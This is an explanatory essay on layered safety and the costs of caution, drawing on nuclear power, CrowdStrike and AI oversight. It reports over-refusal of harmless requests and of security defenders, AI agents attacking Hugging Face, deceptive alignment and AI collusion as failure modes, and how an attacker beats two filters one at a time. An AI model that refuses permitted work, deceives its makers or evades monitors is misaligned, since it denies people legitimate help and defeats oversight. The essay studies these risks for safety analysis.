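The covariance is positive if the builder and the checker tend to do badly on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder makes a mistake on 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, so the average is 10%. The checker misses mistakes at the same rates. A mistake then gets through on 1.8% of tasks, nearly all of them hard, compared with the 1% you would get by multiplying the averages.

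Now suppose the checker works differently, so that it finds the builder's hard tasks easy and the builder's easy tasks hard. Each still fails on 10% of tasks on average, but a mistake gets through on only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. So two layers can do better than independent ones if each is strong where the other is weak.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

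AI developers often use one language model to judge or check another's work, but using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

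Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, that number is

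n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In a panel of ten judges built from smaller, openly available models, the correlation between judges was about 0.21, so the ten carried as much information as 3.5 independent judges. For the three leading models the correlation was 0.56, so they carried as much information as about 1.4 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent judges and did no better than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The models' agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

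Most layers of protection can each stop a failure alone, without the agreement a majority vote requires. If a fence fails, a guard can still stop the thief. In Kohli's test, the average judge was wrong about 32% of the time, but all nine were wrong on only 5% of the questions. A system that needed just one judge to be right would therefore have failed about a sixth as often as a single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The difficulty is knowing which model to believe. A safeguard that acts on every lone objection will catch more dangers but also block many harmless requests.

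Some of the overlap comes from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes some of that agreement to mistakes in the answer key. More importantly, these studies mostly test models on exam questions, programming and judgements of quality, so they don't show how often two monitors would miss the same attempt at sabotage. Ghanem admits that nobody has directly measured whether AI models that write software, defend it and test it all fail together.

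### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked the same question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their makers intend. They chose seven techniques and considered whether each could fail under seven conditions:

- Nobody is willing to accept the cost or the loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its makers' goals.
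- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 |
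| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
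| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. But all three could fail under the same five conditions, so combining them would not protect against any of the five. Six of the seven techniques could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only that weakness. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but Dung and Mai doubt private companies would adopt them because they would be too costly or too limited in performance.

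The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, based on published research, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their text and table don't always match. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they rate it as prone to neither. They also left out monitoring and safety tests of finished models, which are among the layers a company would be most likely to add. The table shows only whether a technique could fail under a given condition, not how likely that condition is, so nobody can calculate a β from it. The table is most useful for keeping a developer from counting three versions of the same idea as three layers.

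### When the layer causes the accident

An extra layer can also do harm, because it is a new part that can break or interfere with the rest of the system. Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that redundancy can make a system less reliable simply because it adds components.

An added safety layer can cause the kind of accident whose effects it was meant to limit. This happened at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium to cool its fuel. Late in the project, its builders fitted zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel to protect the structure if molten fuel fell on it. In October 1966, a plate that had come loose blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor did not run again until 1970.

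On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update to help its software recognise a type of attack on Windows computers. The update called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking updates, but a bug in the tool let this one through, and the company sent it to all the affected customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

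The software could do so much damage because it ran in the core of Windows, where it had the best chance of catching an attacker. Customers may still have been better off with it, because it may have stopped many attacks over the years. But they had bought it to protect against their computers all failing at once, and it had become a shared cause of such failures.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper on whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure, the political scientist Scott Sagan described more general ways for redundancy to backfire. One is that extra parts can interact in ways nobody planned for. Adding guards also raises the chance that one of them is a thief. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to steal nuclear material, a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one who would.

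People may also take less care when they think somebody else is responsible. Suppose one inspector catches 90% of faults. Two inspectors who both stayed that careful would miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches 60%, together they miss 16%, which is more than the 10% one careful inspector would miss. Something like this happened in July 2012 at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. Some cameras were broken, false alarms were common, and guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work.

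Sagan also warned that people who feel protected take bigger risks. In January 1986 the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA to launch *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. One of its written reasons was that if the first rubber seal in a joint didn't seat, the second would. But the cold had stiffened both seals. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

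Sagan gave examples of layers causing accidents, not how often they do, and for every layer that causes an accident there may be many that prevent one. Still, even a small chance of causing a disaster can outweigh a layer's benefit. In the beta-factor example, the third layer lowered the chance of disaster by about 1 in 12,500. If the layer's chance of causing the disaster is greater than that, the system is safer without it.

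### What makes a layer worth adding

A good extra layer works on a different principle from the ones already there. The amateur in Yudkowsky's dialogue who stacked twenty codes had twenty layers of the same kind. Ghanem points out that layers from different teams or companies may still share a principle, because two companies may license the same model or train on the same public text. Even using a different type of AI may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same errors. Ghanem has more faith in mathematical proofs and in programs that check code by fixed rules, for the faults they cover. Neither can detect that the specification itself is wrong, so he leaves that to people.

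Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of programs from the same model gained less than 30% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. Overall, groups of five gained 44%, and reliability rose from 88% to 91%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from about 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, though, three leading models gave better answers by themselves because the weaker ones were wrong so often.

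Layers also need to be maintained separately. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet left Miami for Nassau with three engines, any one of which might have been enough to fly it back. Mechanics had serviced all three the night before and left the same small oil seals off each one. All three engines leaked oil and stopped. The crew restarted one and landed safely in Miami. Airlines now try to avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on every engine at once. Staggered updates can protect computer systems in a similar way, and CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after the 2024 crash. However, the machines that wait are exposed to new attacks for longer.

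Finally, somebody has to test the layers together. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes somebody else planted. If it misses 30% of the builder's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and its score on planted mistakes makes it look much better at catching the builder's mistakes than it is.

Joint tests are especially important against attackers, who may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose each of two filters lets through one random attempt in 1,000. If the filters are independent, an attacker needs about a million random attempts to get past both. But if he can see which filter stopped him, and can beat one without undoing his solution to the other, he needs only about 2,000.

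Such tests need care, since the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. They can't prove that several layers will fail together only once in a billion times, but they can expose a large overlap with fairly few tests. If two layers each fail one time in 100, then 10,000 joint tests should produce about one double failure if the layers are independent, and about 11 if β is 0.1.

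## What does too much caution cost?

Even a layer of protection that works perfectly can leave people worse off if the money spent on it would have prevented more harm somewhere else. A hospital that spends $10 million guarding against a very rare chemical leak can't spend that money on nurses. Much of the evidence on the size of these losses comes from nuclear power, and AI companies have begun to report the downsides of their own precautions.

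### Risk against risk

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people can protect themselves by anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, or by resilience, which means keeping money, knowledge and spare capacity that will help with whatever happens. Wildavsky thought anticipation worked well for familiar dangers. But someone who tries to anticipate everything spends most of their effort on things that never happen, and has less left for the danger nobody predicted. The portable pumps that American nuclear plants bought after Fukushima are closer to resilience, since they help no matter what cuts off the power.

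Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer, so a rule that makes people poorer indirectly causes deaths. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million or so of regulatory cost leads to one extra death, because people with less money take worse care of their health. If so, a rule that costs more than $15 million for each life it saves causes more deaths than it prevents. The estimate is shaky, partly because illness also makes people poor.

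Precautions can also cause harm more directly. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a precaution is meant to address, from countervailing risks, which the precaution creates. When American farmers gave up DDT, which builds up in wildlife, many switched to pesticides that break down faster but are more poisonous to the people who spray them. Graham and Wiener want decision-makers to compare the two risks and look for an option that reduces both.

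The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should do something risky until they have shown it to be safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he objected that this forbids everything, including both running a nuclear plant, which might melt down, and closing it, since the coal plant that replaces it will pollute the air. He thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. But he made an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and would accept special precautions against them as long as people consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they bring. Many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers would fall under this exception.

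The complaint that most anticipated dangers never happen is hard to test, because precautions prevent some of them. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted. Italy had spent much less and also had few problems, which supports their conclusion. But countries that started late could use repairs that others had already paid for.

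### The price of a year of life

One way to compare precautions is by their cost per year of life saved. If a $1 million measure gives 20 people five extra years each, it costs $10,000 per life-year. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected such figures for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per life-year was about $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against fatal injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

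Tengs and colleagues counted radiation as a toxic substance, and the costs of controlling it varied widely. A device that narrows the beam of an X-ray machine cost about $23,000 per life-year, while an emission standard for nuclear power plants cost $100 million or more. They put two other controls on radioactive emissions above $1 billion, but Puskin and Bunger (1996), who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found these figures far too high because Tengs and colleagues had copied errors from a secondary source.

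In 1996 Tengs and Graham calculated from 185 of the measures that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by spending the same money on the most effective ones. Graham called the existing spending pattern "statistical murder".

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that much of this money was never spent. The 185 measures included 90 environmental ones, but the EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said that the calculation treated just 20 of the 185 as not implemented, so it must have counted savings from at least 59 rules that no agency had ever imposed. It also counted some measures more than once, including one control on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants that appeared five times.

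Heinzerling, a law professor, weakens the claim about 60,200 lives more than the claim that precautions differ enormously in value. She also shows that regulators do reject measures that cost too much for the benefit they bring. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 study were controls on toxic substances, and no agency ever adopted any of those nine. In the 1996 study, over half of the extra lives would have been saved through medicine, where the country was neglecting cheap precautions.

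Heinzerling's objection to discounting matters most for rare disasters. Tengs and Graham reduced the value of future years of life by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counted as an eighth of a year. At that rate, she points out, the deaths of a billion people in 500 years matter less than one death today. If a sea wall saved lives only in its thirtieth year, those lives would count for less than a quarter of their undiscounted value. Economists have reason to discount money, because people can invest it, but it is much less obvious that a life saved later is worth less.

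### How much did safety rules add to the cost of reactors?

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Safety rules also multiplied, and the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, builders had to record the exact location of every foot of safety-related wire, the names of the crew who installed it and the reel it came from.

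People who blame safety rules for the rising cost of nuclear plants often cite *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and administration, made up 72% of the increase in the cost of a standard plant between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of the rise in indirect costs, but nobody has measured how much.

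To estimate how much safety work added to costs, the researchers studied the containment building on its own. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Roughly another 40% came from crews becoming less productive for other reasons, such as poor morale and missing tools, and about 30% came from research and development. The Institute for Progress misreports the first figure as regulation's share of the whole plant's cost increase, but it covers only the direct construction costs of the containment, which made up 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987.

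Even for the containment, the 30% figure understates the cost of safety. The later design had a steel shell five times as thick, partly so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps or operators. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the thicker shell under research and development because it also served other goals. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* fairly sums up their finding by calling safety rules only one of numerous factors.

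The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much more. The think tank, which supports nuclear power, points out that costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. The first jump followed a 1971 court decision that required regulators to study each plant's environmental effects. Plants finished under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

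These figures come from a 2016 study that the essay's author helped to write. AEI, another think tank, relies on the same study when it calls new requirements for half-built plants the best-documented cause of rising American costs, so the two sources aren't independent. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler complained in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that the study used "cherry picked" data from an unpublished data set. They particularly doubted the figures for France, South Korea and India. The American jump after 1979 is less doubtful, but inflation, high interest rates and bad management also drove up costs in those years.

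Much of the cost came from rules that changed during construction. A designer can easily allow for a pipe through a beam on a drawing. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut it, strengthen it or move the whole pipe while other crews wait. A 1980 survey found that craft workers at nuclear plants spent nearly 75% of their hours unproductively. Some of the late changes were necessary, though. Designers hadn't considered earthquakes until somebody proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. Designing for earthquakes would have been much cheaper if they had planned for them earlier, in the way Tohoku Electric planned ahead by choosing high ground for Onagawa.

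The Breakthrough Institute says the rules introduced after 1979 added little safety because nuclear power was already extraordinarily safe. The operating record can't settle this. Suppose the rules cut the rate of meltdowns from 1 in 4,000 reactor-years to 1 in 20,000. American plants have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since then, so the chance of no meltdown in that time would have been 37% without the rules and 82% with them. No meltdown happened, which is slight evidence that the rules worked.

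### The evacuation of Fukushima

About 150,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident. The authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster. Most of those who died were old people whose care broke down or who became exhausted after several moves. The total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths.

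Radiation has probably killed far fewer. The Japanese government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's death from lung cancer. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University estimated that the accident would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. Philip Thomas, a British risk researcher, and his colleagues concluded in 2017 that the health benefit of moving people away permanently had not justified the harm.

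But the officials who ordered people to leave in March 2011 didn't know that the wind would carry most of the radioactive material out to sea, or that the damage would stop at three reactors. Ordering the first evacuation was more reasonable than keeping people away for years. Evacuation also doesn't have to be so deadly. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied five nursing homes near the plant and found that residents were about 2.7 times as likely to die after moving as before. The effect varied widely between homes, and residents of one were no more likely to die after moving. Frail people may do better if they shelter indoors until staff can move them with proper care, as long as the building keeps most of the radiation out.

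Too little caution before the accident also contributed to these deaths. TEPCO's managers could have prevented them by acting on the estimate of a 15.7-metre wave, because nobody would then have needed to evacuate.

### Replacing nuclear power with coal and gas

After the accident, Japan gradually shut down all its remaining reactors, and Germany closed eight of its 17 in 2011. Both countries burned more fossil fuel than they would have with the reactors running.

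Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions of Japan after the nuclear shutdown. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared deaths in 21 large Japanese cities and found that more people died in very cold weather when electricity was more expensive, presumably because they used less heating. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The weak yen and expensive imported gas also pushed up prices, so the shutdown may not have caused all of these deaths.

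Suppose that running the reactors in those years would have risked another accident with 2,300 indirect deaths. The shutdown would have saved more lives on average than the estimated 1,280 it took only if the chance of that accident was above 56%. At the historical world rate of one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years, about 50 reactors running for four years would have had only a 5% chance of a melt. But the shutdown also gave inspectors time to look for the kind of mistake TEPCO had made, which may have made the restarted reactors safer for decades. An accident can also ruin a region without killing many people.

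Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate which plants would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost about $12 billion a year in total. Their published version puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

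Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato used a simpler method. They multiplied the lost nuclear power by the average number of deaths coal causes per unit of electricity, and estimated that Japan and Germany could have avoided 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. Their estimate is so large because they assumed that every unit of nuclear power could have replaced coal, although Japan mostly made up for the lost nuclear power by burning more gas, which is much cleaner.

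Supporters of the German closures reply that coal use fell over the following decade as wind and solar power grew, but it could have fallen faster with the reactors still running. A better reply is that the promise to close the reactors helped win political support for wind and solar power. If so, the studies should not assume that Germany would have built as much of both with its reactors open. Nobody can check this directly, but even a sceptic would find it hard to argue that the closures caused no deaths.

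### Should radiation be as low as reasonably achievable?

American rules limit the radiation dose from a nuclear plant to 5,000 millirems a year for a worker and 100 for a member of the public. For about 50 years they have also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below those limits.

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. In a common version of the model, 100 millirems gives a person about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. People living within a few miles of a nuclear plant receive about 0.1 millirem a year from it, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). Under the model, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 20 million a year.

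Reason reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the evidence and found no consistent sign of harm below 10,000 millirems if people receive the dose slowly. They proposed raising the public limit to 500 millirems a year and keeping the workers' limit at 5,000. But even a real effect would be hard to detect at those doses. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that if 100 people each received 10,000 millirems, about one would get cancer as a result and about 42 would get it from other causes.

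In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model because nobody had produced convincing evidence of a safe threshold, as The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reports. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the proposal keeps the model, because the evidence still doesn't support a safe threshold, but replaces ALARA with "a graded approach to dose management".

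The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour with a second rule that people must drive as slowly as they reasonably can. He said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that the uncertainty makes it hard to design reactors, which the country urgently needs because AI data centres use so much electricity. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, called ALARA a fair idea that had forced companies into ever stricter measures.

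Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without ALARA, companies would lose the incentive to keep up the practices that protect people. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. If a neighbour's dose rose from 0.1 millirem to the legal limit of 100, the risk would rise a thousandfold under the model. The proposal would also let some workers exceed the usual limit in special circumstances.

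ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes that other countries have adopted the ALARA principle too. A simpler remedy for the complaint that "reasonably" is vague is to state a price. NRC rules from 1975 required a plant to add equipment to reduce its emissions if this cost less than $1,000 for each rem (1,000 millirems) spared to somebody nearby. At the usual estimate of cancer risk, that is about $2 million per death prevented. The agency could update the price and apply it everywhere, so designers would know when to stop. In August 2026, shortly before public comment closed, the new rule was due to take effect in early 2027 at the soonest.

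### What do AI safeguards cost?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. A small program checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI estimates this adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If running those models took a quarter of a company's computing, the monitoring would raise the total by 5%. OpenAI also said that stricter security for its research had caused "significant costs and delays".

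Chatbot safeguards now need much less computing. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that read a user's requests and the model's answers and block help with dangerous weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer. About a year later the company reported a version that added roughly 1%. This filter does a simpler job than OpenAI's monitoring, so the computing needed for that monitoring may not fall as much.

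A safeguard can also block harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that look dangerous to a careless reader, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model refused more than a third of them. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, and refusal rates measured in real use are far lower. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked an extra 0.38% of requests, and the later version about 0.05%. On a service with 100 million requests a day, even the lower rate means about 50,000 refusals daily. A user can rephrase a blocked question, but a doctor asking about a poison may not have time to.

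Almost all these numbers come from the companies. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to overstate the burden of safety measures, and one that sells a safe product has a reason to understate how often that product refuses requests. In 1974 the American plastics industry warned that a rule protecting workers from vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, might eliminate two million jobs. Manufacturers complied within about two years, and the industry kept growing. OpenAI's 20% is a more modest claim, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the company's records.

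### Too many alarms

A monitor also takes up people's attention. Suppose it watches a million AI sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and only nine are real. If each takes half an hour to check, the company needs more than 60 people working full time to read them, and each person will see a real one about once every seven working days.

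People who hear constant false alarms stop responding. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85% and 99% of alarms from bedside monitors needed no action. It had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years, including cases where staff had turned the alarm down or off.

OpenAI has automated investigators look at alerts first. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example and one in ten of the real ones, staff would see about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real, but one more real danger would be missed each day. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the work concerned if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. False alarms can therefore disrupt work, which gives the company a strong motive to reduce them. It could do this by improving the monitor or by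 making it less sensitive.

### Defenders who can't get help

An engineer may need to attack her own system to test a repair. Because of the "proof of concept or get out" norm, she may also need a working attack before anybody takes her warning seriously. An AI model that refuses to write attacks will refuse her as well as criminals, since both may send the same request.

AI companies can lift the restriction for people they trust, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Large companies qualify most easily. A volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of hospitals use may have no employer to vouch for him, though his code may need checking more than a large company's.

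Refusing to help defenders does more harm when attackers can get an unrestricted model that is almost as good, because it gives attackers an advantage. Otherwise, a delay of a few months may let defenders repair the worst flaws first. A company can also help find and fix flaws but refuse to write complete attacks, which would meet many of the engineer's needs at little risk.

### Would a careful laboratory be overtaken?

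The most far-reaching objection to caution in AI is that a careful company will lose the lead to a careless one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

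Some invented numbers show when that would be true. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 60% chance of being first to build a very powerful system, with a 5% chance of disaster if it does. A rival has the other 40%, with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%.

If the careful laboratory pauses, its own risk falls to 3%, but its chance of being first falls to 30%. The total is now

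0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.9%,

so the pause has made disaster more likely. But if the rival's risk is 6% instead of 10%, the pause lowers the total from 5.4% to 5.1%. With these numbers, pausing helps whenever the rival's risk is below 7%.

A laboratory cannot easily judge how much more careful it is than its rivals. If each one believes that it is the safest and must therefore stay ahead, none of them will pause. The calculation also assumes that the rival will carry on even if the laboratory pauses. A public pause might persuade the rival to slow down, or give a government a reason to make everyone do so. A company that drops its pledge also makes it easier for others to drop theirs.

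A pledge that a company would break under pressure offers little protection, and withdrawing it may be more honest. Anthropic could also have promised to pause if its main competitors paused too. Such a promise would not slow Anthropic down while the others refused, and it would remove their excuse that somebody else would race ahead. It would work only if each company could check that the others had stopped.

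## What does secrecy cost, and when does it protect?

Checks between companies require some openness, but a cautious company often has reasons to exclude outsiders. To guard against a failure, engineers have to work out how it could happen, and if somebody could cause the failure on purpose, a good description of it also serves as instructions for doing so.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is one example. A general idea, such as that splitting atoms could make a bomb, may be enough for a skilled person. Even repeating something already published can do harm by drawing attention to it. Someone who wants to do damage has many options to consider, and a public list of the defenders' worst fears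 greatly narrows his search.

Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, and the attempt made it a bestseller.

Keeping a secret is harder when many people hold it, because any one of them can let it out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even if everybody means well. Suppose 20 laboratories each discover a technique that would do more harm than good if published. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

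1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them whether to publish. The proposed remedy is for each to publish only if the group would favour it, for example by a majority vote.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history doesn't support this remedy, and that the people who came up with the idea concede this. Many advances began with somebody who ignored the majority. A group can also make the opposite mistake and block harmless work. If ten reviewers can each veto a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, they will block about 65% of harmless papers.

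### The graphite secret

Nuclear physics provides the strongest case for secrecy. In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject before anybody knew whether a bomb was possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

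Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but ask the editors to delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Several leading British and American physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because an American news service wrongly reported that a team in Washington had already announced the important result. In April 1939 the French group published its estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. According to Weart, the paper prompted German scientists to write to their government about uranium, and an official research programme followed.

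The secrecy campaign did better in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, looked suitable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually asked him to keep it secret. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee, without government involvement, to read papers on fission before journals printed them. He expected journals to publish the sensitive ones later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

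In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme gave up graphite for heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes the usual story that Bothe blundered. The best German graphite was unsuitable because it contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was also short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel. The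 Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and because the government gave their orders top priority.

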